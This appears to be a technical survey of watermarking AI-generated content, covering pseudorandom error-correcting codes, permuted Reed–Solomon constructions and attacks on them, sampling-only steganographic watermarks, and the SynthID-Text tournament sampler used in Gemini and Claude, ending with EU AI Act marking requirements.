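Some editors can submit text to the detector and learn from its answers. Alrabiah and colleagues cover this case by comparing a code with an imaginary trusted server. The server answers each encoding request with a fresh random string, which it records with the message. It decodes a string only if the string is close enough to one on record. A pseudorandom code keeps no such record, but it is ideal if no efficient adversary who can query both the encoder and the decoder can tell it from this server.

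Alrabiah and colleagues show how to make an ideal code from any code that carries one bit and survives adversaries who have seen earlier codewords. The conversion requires only a PRF, which exists whenever a pseudorandom code does. Assuming subexponential LPN, they apply it to a variant of Christ and Gunn's code and get an ideal code that tolerates errors in any fixed fraction of the bits below a quarter. If the encoding key is public, they obtain a comparable guarantee in the random oracle model, but the code tolerates a smaller fraction of errors.

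A provider may also want protection against forgery. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) require that nobody can produce text that triggers the detector unless it is close to something the watermarked model wrote. Changing one word of a text invalidates an ordinary signature, so their scheme instead signs a property-preserving hash of the text, which lets a verifier judge whether another text is close to the original. In one version, the verifier can also recover the model's original wording from an edited copy and judge whether the provider should be held responsible for the edited text.

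Lin and colleagues show that any standard signature scheme can be made robust in this way with a suitable hash. One-way functions are enough for the signature. The watermark must also hide the signature in the text and preserve it through edits, so they use a form of robust steganography that existing watermarks already provide. The separation still applies if the whole scheme must be undetectable and tolerate a constant rate of substitutions, and the steganography then needs an assumption such as LPN.

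In *Quantum Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Hsieh and Yamada (2026) returned to the pseudorandom function, the tool that fails in the block code. Assuming LPN is subexponentially hard for quantum computers, they built one whose input the key holder can recover even after a constant fraction of the output bits flip. They used it to hide and protect quantum states, and left open whether any of this could be used to watermark quantum data.

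## Codes built by secretly permuting a known code

The codes built from LPN and similar problems hide a pattern of only about log n positions, which an attacker can find in quasipolynomial time. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ and colleagues, posted December 2025, published at STOC 2026) describes codes with no such short pattern. The provider scrambles a well-known error-correcting code with a secret key, and the decoder uses the whole codeword.

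The scrambling has three parts:

1. The key contains a random order for the n positions. The encoder rearranges every codeword in this order.
2. The key also contains a random substitution table for each position, which replaces each symbol with another.
3. The encoder adds fresh noise to each codeword, replacing each symbol with a random one with probability η.

The permuted codes conjecture states that no efficient observer can distinguish the results from random strings, even given polynomially many of them. It applies to any constant η above zero and any linear code whose "dual distance" grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The dual distance is the smallest number of positions that a linear equation can link in every codeword. Requiring it to be large excludes codes with short parity checks, which an attacker could search for.

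In 2024, Christ and Gunn suggested shuffling a binary code and adding noise, but they had little evidence that the result was secure and didn't specify which codes to use.

### A toy example

Consider a Reed–Solomon code whose messages are straight lines, f(x) = a + bx, with arithmetic modulo 7. A codeword lists the line's values at x = 0, 1, …, 6. The line 3 + 2x gives 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 1. One possible key scrambles it like this:

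| Slot | Holds the value at x = | Value | After the slot's table | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The decoder undoes the tables and the reordering. Slot 5 gives a wrong value, but the other six points still lie on 3 + 2x, and any other line passes through at most two of the seven. If the decoder accepts a string whenever some line passes through at least six points, it accepts about one in 390 unrelated strings.

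This code is far too small to be secure. Two different lines cross at most once, so without noise two different codewords agree in at most one slot. Two random strings of this length agree in two or more slots 26% of the time. The key can't hide this difference, because it reorders and relabels both codewords in the same way, which leaves the number of agreements unchanged. The real construction uses polynomials of degree n^(1/5), so two different codewords can agree in up to n^(1/5) slots without noise, and random strings almost never agree in more.

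### Why the scrambling takes three steps

Christ and colleagues list what goes wrong if the encoder omits any one step:

| Omitted step | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Noise | Two papers in 2021 broke this version for Reed–Solomon codes. |
| Substitution tables | A new algebraic attack breaks this version for Reed–Solomon codes. |
| Reordering | With bits, adding two codewords cancels the effect of the tables and leaves an ordinary codeword with about twice the noise, which the code's own decoder can recognise. |

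The algebraic attack looks for equations that hold at every position. For example, if u and v are the symbols at the same position in the codewords of the polynomials x² and x³, then u³ = v². Reordering the positions doesn't affect this equation. Other sets of Reed–Solomon codewords also satisfy equations of unusually low degree.

To detect such equations, the attack multiplies the symbols of several codewords, position by position, in every combination of up to r factors. It writes each list of products as a row of a matrix and computes the rank, which is the number of independent rows. For n = 100,000 and polynomials of degree 10, the proof uses five codewords and r = 100. The products are then polynomials of degree at most 1,000, so the noise-free positions contribute at most 1,001 to the rank. If the noise rate is at most 7.8%, about two thirds of the positions are noise-free in all five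 codewords. The rank therefore averages at most about 34,300, compared with at least about 60,000 for random strings. Separate substitution tables prevent the attack because they relabel the symbols differently at each position, so no single equation fits all positions.

The three weaknesses don't all concern the same code. Together they show that the general conjecture needs every step, but a particular code may need fewer. With binary codes, for example, the tables provide no extra security, because an observer can cancel them by adding codewords in pairs.

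### The evidence

The conjecture follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers formulated in 2021 for looking up database entries privately. In a permuted puzzle, a single secret permutation relabels every possible pair of position and symbol. Each sample shows the labels for a random selection of positions.

Two labels for the same position never appear in one sample, while labels for different positions eventually do, so anyone with enough samples can work out which labels share a position. They can then put the labels in a consistent order and fill the gaps with random symbols. This turns the puzzles into noisy permuted codewords, so an efficient attack on the codewords would also break the puzzles. The link is useful because other researchers already had a reason to attack the puzzles. But the puzzles are not much older than the codes, and their first version,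 proposed in 2017 without noise, was broken four years later.

A second piece of evidence, which relies on no assumption, is that about log n noisy codewords are jointly almost uniform when the alphabet has a fixed size, even to an observer with unlimited computing power. The order of the positions is secret, so the observer can only count how often each combination of symbols occurs across the samples. The code's large dual distance removes correlations among small sets of positions, and noise weakens correlations among large sets.

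For a binary code with n = 10,000, a dual distance of 1,000 and η = 10%, the bound limits an observer's advantage to about one in 23 million for two codewords, but gives no guarantee for three. No proof of this kind could handle far more than log n codewords, since the key has only about n log n bits of randomness and each codeword falls short of full randomness by an amount proportional to n. The result doesn't cover the Reed–Solomon codes in the main construction, whose alphabet grows with n.

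Christ and colleagues found no attack on the full conjecture, and they consider it plausible that even attackers with subexponential time, 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0, would fail. They also proved that quasipolynomial-time attacks can break a wide class of other designs, in which a codeword contains a random string and a single bit computed from it that usually survives noise. In the permuted codes, no single bit has this property.

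### Why rely on a new conjecture

Christ and colleagues cite the two 2025 separations to explain why pseudorandom codes need a particular assumption of this kind, but the separations cover only black-box constructions. Permuted codes, like the LPN-based ones, are outside the theorems because their codewords are far from random to someone with the key.

A more familiar assumption would still be preferable. Christ and colleagues ask whether LPN or learning with errors (LWE) could give a pseudorandom code with subexponential security. LWE resembles LPN but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on it. They also suggest variants such as sparse LPN and ring LWE. The known LPN-based codes don't achieve subexponential security because their checks are short.

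### Surviving insertions and deletions

Christ and colleagues write each symbol in binary after its position number, so that it can still be identified after it shifts. The codeword is a sequence of these labelled pieces for randomly chosen positions. The decoder reads every stretch of the right length as a possible piece and collects candidate symbols for each position. A standard algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes then finds any polynomial that matches the candidates at enough positions.

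With n = 100,000 and polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 40,000 pieces of 34 bits, or 1.36 million bits. The theorem allows one insertion or deletion per 400 bits, or 3,400 here, and each damages at most one piece. The pieces cover about 33,000 different positions. About 28,500 of these still have the right candidate after the encoder's noise (one symbol in 32) and the edits. The algorithm needs 10,000, while a random polynomial would match at about 14.

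The pieces get longer as n grows, so at a fixed edit rate nearly all of them eventually contain an edit. The decoder therefore also includes as candidates all pieces that differ from the received one by a few edits. This adds wrong candidates, but few enough for the algorithm to handle. This gives the first binary pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of edits chosen by an adversary.

### Editors who hold the key

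The number of surviving pieces doesn't depend on which ones the editor damages. For every key, nearly every codeword stays recognisable after any set of edits within the limit, so the guarantee holds even if the editor knows the key and has unlimited computing power. Christ and colleagues call this strongly adaptive robustness. Earlier codes lacked it because an editor who knew their hidden checks could target them and remove the mark with far fewer changes. This weakness matters in practice because attackers can often recover those codes' keys at realistic settings.

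A provider could therefore give courts or newspapers the key to run the detector themselves, without making the mark easier to remove. But the encoder uses the same key, so anyone who can check for the mark can also forge it. Preventing forgery would require an additional safeguard, such as a digital signature.

The code also has no public encoding, unlike Christ and Gunn's. To let others add the mark, a provider would have to give them the permutations, and *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* points out that the conjecture no longer seems to apply once an adversary knows the permutations.

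### A watermark for text with little entropy

A watermark needs a code that tolerates far more errors, because predictable text differs from the codeword in nearly half of its bits. With so many errors, a received piece could have come from a huge number of originals, and the lists of candidates would be too long to be useful. The position numbers make this worse because they take up half of each piece. Christ and colleagues therefore put several values of the polynomial after each position number, which gives a "folded" Reed–Solomon code. This requires a slight variant of the conjecture, since a folded code isn't linear over its larger symbols.

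They obtain the first undetectable watermark that survives a constant rate of edits in text with constant entropy per token. For any constant α above zero, it tolerates an edit rate of order α⁷. The formal theorem treats each bit as a token and requires slightly more than 8α bits of entropy per binary digit:

| Text | Entropy per binary digit | α | α⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to coin flips | 0.8 | 0.1 | One edit in 10 million bits |
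| 1.7 bits of entropy per 17-digit token | 0.1 | 0.0125 | One edit in 21 trillion bits |

These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, but they show that the theorem has no direct practical use. Detection is also too slow, because it takes time λ^(O(1/α⁴)), and 1/α⁴ is 10,000 in the first row and about 41 million in the second. Christ and colleagues leave open whether the edit rate and the detection time can be improved. Mazor and colleagues' scheme, which relies on the same conjecture, already reduces the exponent in the edit rate to about four, though for a different measure of entropy.

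### Attacks and alternatives from 2026

In November 2026, Liu and Sakzad used the weakness of the toy code to attack the permuted Reed–Solomon code. An observer without the key counts the symbols on which each pair of responses agrees. Noise brings these counts close to those for random strings, so each pair provides little evidence and the observer has to combine many. For polynomials with k coefficients, the number of responses needed grows roughly as 2^(k log k). When k is n^(1/5), this grows faster than any polynomial in n, so the attack does not refute the conjecture.

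The attack is a greater concern at practical lengths, where k has to be small enough for the decoder to work. Liu and Sakzad considered a watermark that uses only binary decisions in which neither outcome has a probability above 80%. Without such a filter, the text would disagree with the codeword too often for an efficient decoder to recover even a straight line. They calculated how many responses the attack needs if editing corrupts another 10% or 20% of the symbols:

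| | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 300-word responses | 2⁴⁸ to 2⁵⁸ | 2²⁹ to 2³² |
| 500-word responses | 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸⁵ | 2³⁹ to 2⁴² |
| Length at which the attack needs 2¹²⁸ responses | 1,000 to 1,600 words | 3,500 to 4,400 words |

The lowest figure, 2²⁹, is about 540 million responses under one key, and the observer would need to compare about 2⁵⁷ pairs. That takes a lot of computation but is far short of the usual 128-bit security target. Stricter filters reduce the lengths in the last row to roughly 400 to 560 words for GPT-2 and 1,010 to 1,430 for Llama-2-7B. A better attack could weaken all of these settings.

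Liu and Sakzad also ran the attack on real model output, using tiny codes of 17 symbols and polynomials with two or three coefficients. It separated marked from unmarked text perfectly with 1,000 GPT-2 responses and almost perfectly with 500 from Llama-2-7B. In these tests, the attacker knew which decisions carried the code. The version for insertions and deletions remains untested.

In June 2026, Dyseryn and colleagues addressed the lack of public encoding. They started from a binary form of Reed–Solomon codes that Christ and colleagues had suggested as one example for their conjecture. A provider could make encoding public by publishing a shuffled generating matrix, a table from which anyone can compute codewords. Dyseryn and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can tell this matrix from a random one. Their attack doesn't contradict the permuted codes conjecture, because the matrix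 contains no noise and the secret-key scheme never reveals it.

Multiplying the matrix by one with only a few nonzero entries in each row solves the problem. The resulting code has public encoding and plausible subexponential security, and it tolerates substitutions in any fixed fraction of the bits below one sixth. Its security rests on another new family of assumptions, for which the evidence is heuristic.

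## Watermarking with sampling access only

Codes based on LPN or on secret permutations avoid the 2025 separation by relying on specific hard problems. Better access to the language model might be another way to avoid it. A provider can read the model's next-token probabilities, while a company that rents the model may see only finished text. If robust watermarks are hard to build because the watermarker lacks these probabilities, a provider who has them might need only one-way functions. The first step in testing this idea is to determine how much a watermarker can do with samples alone, which steganographers studied long before chatbots became common.

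### Hiding a bit by drawing again

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that one-way functions are enough to hide messages in ordinary communication. Alice can draw innocent documents, such as photographs of a street, but nobody can calculate how probable each photograph is. In the journal version of 2009, she hides one bit for Bob like this:

1. A PRF, whose key Alice and Bob share, assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible document.
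2. Alice draws a document and sends it if its bit is the one she wants.
3. Otherwise, she draws a second document and sends it without checking its bit.

If the two draws differ, Bob reads the right bit with probability 3/4. Alice repeats the bit over several documents, using a counter to give each one a fresh assignment of bits, and Bob takes the majority of the bits he reads.

Alice stops after two draws because drawing until she found a match could give her away. Suppose she normally writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. One time in four, only "no" has the right bit, so she would always send it. One time in four, only "yes" has the right bit, so she would never send "no". In the other half of cases, the two words have the same bit, and she would send "no" 10% of the time. Overall, she would write "no" 30% of the time instead of 10%. Stopping after two draws removes this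 bias. Alice sends a given document either as a first draw with the right bit or as a second draw after a first with the wrong bit, and each case contributes half of the document's normal probability.

*Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) describes a scheme that hides w bits in one document. The sender draws documents until the PRF's w-bit output matches the message, but replaces that output with fresh coin flips whenever a document repeats. The sender therefore accepts each draw independently with probability 2^(−w), so the documents keep their normal distribution. The receiver occasionally misreads a repeated document.

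### What each hidden bit costs

This method takes about 2^w draws per document, and Dedić and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if the sender knows only how to draw documents and how much entropy they have. Such a sender has to send something it has drawn, because a document it made up would probably be one that never occurs in normal communication. After N draws from one document's distribution, it holds documents that decode to at most N of the 2^w possible messages, so a random message is among them with probability at most N/2^w. As reliability and secrecy approach perfection, the full theorem gives an average of at least 2^w/(2e) draws per document, where e is about 2.718:

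| Hidden bits per document | Draws with the method above | Proven minimum average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 (no real restriction) |
| 8 | 256 | 47 |
| 20 | 1 million | 190,000 |

The number of draws grows exponentially only in the number of bits per document. Embedding one bit in each of twenty documents takes about 40 draws in total, if each document has plenty of alternatives.

Language models can provide the documents, but many provably secure steganography schemes that use them require both parties to read the model's probabilities. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang, 2025) proposes one that does not.

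### A text watermark for people who rent a model

Bahri and Wieting's *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* applies the idea of drawing several candidates to watermarking. The watermarker writes the text piece by piece:

1. It draws m continuations of the text so far, each at most k tokens long.
2. For every run of four tokens in a continuation, it computes a pseudorandom number from the run and the secret key. A run that appears in several continuations counts for only one of them.
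3. It combines each continuation's numbers into a score u, scaled to be uniform between 0 and 1.
4. It keeps the continuation with the highest value of u^(m/c), where c is the number of times that continuation came up among the m draws.

The exponent corrects for duplicates. Suppose one continuation, with score u, came up three times in four draws and another, with score v, came up once. The first wins if u^(4/3) exceeds v^4, that is, if v is below u^(1/3). For independent uniform scores, this happens with probability 3/4, which is the first continuation's share of the draws. The finished text therefore has the model's own distribution, provided the scores are independent.

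The detector needs only the text and the key. It adds up the numbers for all the distinct runs of four tokens and checks whether the total is unusually high. A company that resells another company's watermarked model can add its own mark in the same way, since doing so requires only samples from the model.

Bahri and Wieting tested the scheme with Mistral 7B on 5,233 prompts, cutting the responses to lengths between 25 and 250 tokens. The figures below give the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last row is for computer scientist Scott Aaronson's sampler, which uses the model's probabilities.

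| Tokens per piece | Draws per piece | Unedited | 10% of tokens replaced | Paraphrased by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90.2% | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 16 | 97.7% | 93.9% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 32 | 98.2% | 94.0% | 55.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 69.6% | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| 50 | 32 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 51.1% |
| Aaronson's sampler | – | 97.9% | 94.8% | 58.8% |

Sampling access alone works nearly as well as full access here. Extra draws soon stop helping, since going from 16 to 1,024 draws per token left the first figure at 97.7%. Replacing 10% of the tokens destroys about a third of the four-token runs, and paraphrasing leaves almost nothing to detect.

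The scheme is distortion-free but not undetectable. It assigns each run of four tokens the same number in every response, so an observer could find the favoured runs by counting, as they could with Tsur and colleagues' schemes. The 2025 separation therefore doesn't apply to it.

### Choosing among finished outputs

Some interfaces, including those of most image generators, return only complete outputs, so a watermarker can't work piece by piece. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, draw N complete images for a prompt and pass each through a neural network that summarises its content. They convert each summary into a short binary code and use a secret key to score the codes. The watermarker returns an image with a high score, after correcting for codes that came up more than once. An edit that barely changes the summary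 usually leaves the code unchanged.

The choice of network determines which edits the mark survives. With a network that summarises layout, 86% of the detected images remained detectable after another model redrew them as pencil sketches, but only 26% did after a horizontal flip. With a network that summarises style, 26% remained detectable after the sketch and 90% after the flip.

Yossef and colleagues also marked images from OpenAI's closed image interface, using eight candidates for each. When set to flag 20% of unmarked images, the detector found 65% of the marked ones. When images were tested in batches of five, it found 98% of the marked batches at the same false-alarm rate.

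A false-alarm rate of 20% would be useless for accusing anyone, and better engineering can't reduce it very far for single images. Yossef and colleagues prove a limit on every method that returns one of N independent, unaltered outputs. Let α be the probability that the detector flags an ordinary output for the same prompt. It can flag the returned output only if it flags at least one of the N candidates, and it flags each of these with probability α. Therefore

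detection rate ≤ Pr(the detector flags some candidate) ≤ α + α + … + α = Nα.

With 32 candidates per image and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector can find at most 32% of marked images. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it can find at most 0.0032%, and finding half of them would take at least 500,000 candidates per image. The limit applies whatever cryptography the method uses and whether or not it distorts the model's output.

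Christ, Gunn and Zamir's simple scheme redraws a whole response until a PRF of it outputs b zeros. It comes close to this limit because it needs about 2^b draws to achieve a false-alarm rate of 2^(−b). The limit also explains why a single choice can't satisfy the formal definition of a watermark. Soundness requires α to be negligible, and an efficient watermarker can draw only polynomially many candidates, so the product of α and the number of candidates is still negligible.

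### Choosing piece by piece

The argument extends to a text written in k pieces, with N candidates for each. Imagine that the watermarker drew N continuations of every text it might have written, instead of only the one it did write. After k pieces there would be N^k complete texts. Any fixed rule that ignores the key and the content, such as always taking the third continuation, leads to one of these texts. That text is an ordinary sample from the model, so the detector flags it with probability α. Adding up the probabilities for all N^k texts gives

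detection rate ≤ N^k · α.

The watermarker draws only kN continuations, so the limit grows exponentially with the number of pieces while the work grows linearly.

One version of Bahri and Wieting's score makes it easy to compare the limit with what a scheme can achieve. It gives each continuation a random penalty that averages 1, and the watermarker keeps the lowest of the 64 penalties in each piece, which averages 1/64. The detector adds up the penalties. If no run of tokens repeats, the detection rates at one false alarm in a million are:

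| Pieces of 50 tokens | Limit | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064% | 0.0064% |
| 2 | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 3 | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 100% | 66% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% |

Five pieces take 320 draws. A single choice would need about 3.9 million to reach the same detection rate.

Two draws per piece are enough to make both false positives and missed detections negligible. Suppose the watermarker uses Hopper's two-draw method to steer each of k pieces towards a bit known to the detector, and the two draws always differ. About 75% of the pieces in marked text then have the expected bit, compared with 50% in unrelated text. With a detection threshold of 62.5%, each error has probability at most e^(−k/32), which is less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 1,000 pieces.

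The expected bits must also change from one response to the next, so Hopper and colleagues derive the counter from the opening of the communication, much as Christ, Gunn and Zamir later used the opening of a response as a seed. One-way functions and sampling access thus give an undetectable watermark for text whose opening has enough entropy, but an editor who changes the opening destroys the watermark.

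### Why the probabilities do not lift the separation

A watermark embedded with only sampling access can still survive edits. Mazor and colleagues' robust scheme embeds a pseudorandom code by drawing two tokens and choosing between them. It doesn't use the model's token probabilities, so a company could use it through any interface that returns one token at a time. The scheme does need a pseudorandom code, and therefore an assumption such as LPN.

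A designer also can't replace that assumption with fuller access to the model. Suppose a scheme works for any model, reads every next-token probability, uses a PRF as a black box, and is both undetectable and robust to a constant noise rate. By Alrabiah and colleagues' argument, running it on a program that writes "apple" or "orange" with probability 1/2 each gives a pseudorandom code. Every probability the scheme reads is 1/2, which the encoder already knows, so the encoder and decoder have only the PRF to work with. But Garg and colleagues proved that no black-box construction from a PRF gives a pseudorandom code robust to a constant noise rate.

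The same is true of a scheme that uses samples, because the encoder can flip the coins itself. The steganography theorem has a matching exception. Dedić and colleagues point out that there is no meaningful lower bound on the number of draws if the sender knows that every possible document is equally likely, because the sender then doesn't need to draw any. In the coin-flip case, samples, probabilities and even the model's complete source code all give the designer the same information.

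With only samples, the watermarker has to search for an output that carries the mark, which it wouldn't need to do if it had the model's probabilities. The separation instead concerns the detector, which has to recognise the mark after noise has damaged it and doesn't use the model at all in these schemes.

### What the probabilities do buy

A watermark can be detected in shorter texts if the watermarker can read the model's token probabilities instead of only drawing samples. Suppose a token has two possible values with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the watermarker wants it to match a codeword bit. Choosing between two draws gives a match with probability 1/2 + p(1 − p). A watermarker who knows p can raise this to 1/2 + min(p, 1 − p). The length needed for detection is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the excess over 1/2. At p = 0.5, the match rates are 75% and 100%, so the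 two-draw method needs about four times as much text. At p = 0.9, the rates are 59% and 60%, and it needs only about 23% more. Most choices in ordinary prose are lopsided, so knowing the probabilities saves less text there than the p = 0.5 case suggests.

The saving in computation is larger. The interface charges for all the text so far at every request, so Christ, Gunn and Zamir estimate that fetching 8,000 tokens one at a time would cost $960. Fetching the same text in pieces of 50 tokens, with 32 candidates for each piece, would cost about $34 at the same 2023 prices if one request can return all 32. A provider with the probabilities runs the model once and makes all its choices from the result.

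Access to the probabilities also makes an exact guarantee easier to achieve. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's sampler can measure the entropy as it writes, so its watermark remains undetectable for every prompt. With samples alone, a watermarker has to estimate the entropy or assume that there is enough, as Fairoze and colleagues do for their signature scheme. A sampler that knows the probabilities can also favour the codeword as much as possible without biasing the output, whereas searching until a sample matches can distort it, as happened with Alice's "yes" and "no".

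Someone who runs the model can also choose its random seed. Alrabiah and colleagues describe a general method that replaces the seed with a codeword from a pseudorandom code. It works for any generator whose seed the detector can approximately reconstruct from the output. For many image models, the seed is an array of random noise that the model gradually turns into a picture. Yossef and colleagues compared their method with three watermarks that control this noise. All three perfectly separated marked from unmarked images, one image at a time. With 32 candidates, their own method ranked a marked image above an unmarked one 92% of the time, but it matched the others' perfect score when tested on ten images together.

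### Marks for one particular model

The coin-flip argument applies to schemes that must work for any model, but a provider needs a watermark only for its own. The argument extends to this narrower case if the provider's model can write nearly unbiased sequences of two words on request. The encoder can then run that model in place of the coin-flip program. This makes the model part of the encoder, which Garg and colleagues' theorem already allows to be any efficient program.

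A scheme for one model could avoid the black-box separation by assuming that some problem about that model is hard, for instance that nobody can recognise a certain hidden pattern in its text. Its security would then depend on a conjecture about a neural network instead of the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem about noisy equations. This looks like a worse basis for security, because cryptographers have studied LPN for decades, while a conjecture about a particular model would need fresh scrutiny with every new version.

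Anyone can download an open model's weights, replace a watermarking sampler with an ordinary one, and lose no quality. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the mark in the weights. A language model's last layer has a bias for each token, which is a number that makes the token more or less likely everywhere. The scheme adds a small random amount to each bias and uses the list of amounts as the key. The detector adds up the amounts for the tokens in a text, counting each different token once. About 300 tokens are enough for reliable detection.

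Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark requires a much larger change to the biases than adding it did. The ratio grows almost as fast as the square root of the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, the change must be roughly 60 times as large, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original biases is the marked biases, with errors that follow a bell curve in every direction. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases. In experiments with two open models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the strongest attack lowered the detection rate to 50% only after reducing a quality score to 0 out of 100.

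This watermark needs no cryptographic assumption, but it gives up undetectability. If the secret amounts raise the bias of "apple" by 0.3 and lower that of "orange" by 0.2, a model that chose evenly between them will choose "apple" 62% of the time, and the same shift applies in every response. Anyone who can query the original model will notice the difference after a few hundred words. The separation also covers black-box constructions from program obfuscation, with which a provider might try to hide a subtler, keyed sampler inside the published model.

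## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

The watermarks that most people encounter also lack undetectability. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both use SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme published in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024). It requires only a pseudorandom function (PRF) and no assumption about codes. The 2025 separation doesn't affect it because its guarantees are weaker than those of a watermark built from a pseudorandom code (PRC).

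### A tournament for each token

For each new token, the sampler hashes the last four tokens with the secret key to get a seed. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 in each of several layers. The sampler then draws candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them off. In each match, the candidate with the higher score wins, ties are broken at random, and the winners go on to the next layer.

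Suppose the text so far is "For lunch she ate some", and the model is choosing between three words:

| Word | Model's probability | Layer 1 score | Layer 2 score | Layer 3 score | Probability under this seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 29% |
| bread | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 56% |
| rice | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15% |

With three layers, the sampler draws eight candidates, say "soup" four times and the other words twice each. One possible tournament goes like this:

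- Layer 1: "bread" beats "soup", "soup" meets another "soup", "rice" beats "soup", and "bread" beats "rice" on a coin toss.
- Layer 2: "soup" beats "bread", and "bread" beats "rice" on a coin toss.
- Layer 3: "bread" beats "soup" and becomes the next token.

The next seed comes from "she ate some bread", which gives every word new scores.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 layers, which would take over a billion draws per token. The sampler can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities directly. If q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1 in a layer, that layer's matches multiply the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q and that of every other token by 1 − q. Three such steps give the last column of the table.

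The detector recomputes the scores from the text and the key and averages them. Unmarked text averages 1/2. In marked text, a token has a first-layer score of 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − c)/4, where c is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. This probability is 65.5% in the example, 62.5% for two equally likely tokens and 50% for a token that is certain. Later layers add less because the earlier ones have concentrated the probabilities on a few tokens.

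### One response or many

Over random seeds, any given token scores 1 half the time and q averages 1/2, so the multiplier averages exactly 1 and each token keeps the model's own probability. This holds only if every match has two competitors. More competitors strengthen the watermark but reduce text quality somewhat, and Dathathri and colleagues offer that version for cases where detection matters most.

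To extend the guarantee to a whole response, the sampler has to handle repeated phrases. If the same four tokens occur twice, they give the same seed, and the text can fall into a loop. The sampler therefore records the four-token windows it has used and leaves the next token unmarked when one recurs. If it clears the record after each response, the scheme is distortion-free for one response. Google put this version into Gemini. If it keeps the record for K responses, the guarantee covers those K responses together.

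An observer can still detect the one-response version by asking the same question repeatedly. In the published algorithm, the last four tokens of the prompt seed the first token of the answer. Suppose a user asks for one word, "apple" or "orange", and the unmarked model picks each half the time. Two unmarked answers then agree half the time, while two answers marked with 30 layers agree at least 90% of the time, because the same seed favours the same word.

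If a provider kept the record forever, each window would carry the mark only once, and no efficient observer could notice it. But common phrases would soon stop carrying the mark. A program that writes only "apple" and "orange" has 16 possible windows, so it would produce only about 16 marked words. The sampler would also need a memory, like the scheme that numbers its responses, and the separation covers only encoders without memory.

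Edits do limited damage because the windows are short. Replacing one token affects its own scores and the seeds of the next four tokens. If an editor replaces a random 10% of the tokens, about 59% of the scores survive (0.9⁵), and detection needs roughly three times as much text. Inserting or deleting a token also spoils only nearby scores. Paraphrasing does more damage because it changes most of the windows. Dathathri and colleagues measured how well the mark survives edits and paraphrasing, but their guarantees cover distortion, not robustness.

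As with the seeds in the block code, a longer window recurs less often but is less likely to survive editing. Four tokens often survive, but they also recur across responses. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's 128-bit seeds, which take about 75 tokens, practically never recur, but when 10% of tokens are replaced, a seed and the token after it survive only about once in 3,000 times. SynthID-Text avoids the separation by allowing seeds to repeat.

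### From Gemini to Claude

Before the 2024 publication, Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference. These results support the claim that single answers keep their quality, but they are weaker evidence about variety between answers, which Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge the watermark reduces somewhat. On Gemma 7B, a small open model, the 30-layer tournament added 0.57% to the time per token.

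Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a version of the same watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and a few preceding words determine which word is chosen when several would work equally well. Code and factual passages carry less of the signal because they leave fewer such choices. The article calls the pattern "undetectable to the reader", but this claim doesn't cover an observer who counts words over many responses. The article doesn't give the number of preceding words used or the number of layers.

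The mark now covers many current and older Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that detection may fail if the text is very short or if someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it. On some older models, the mark may also be unreliable when a developer changes the sampling settings. A positive result does not prove authorship, because a person may have written the text and asked Claude to translate it.

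In the summer of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Google said that SynthID watermarked text from the Gemini app and website, while OpenAI's page on provenance listed images and audio but not text.

### The robustness that European law requires

Anthropic gives the European Union's AI Act as its reason for watermarking. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) has required providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as such. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

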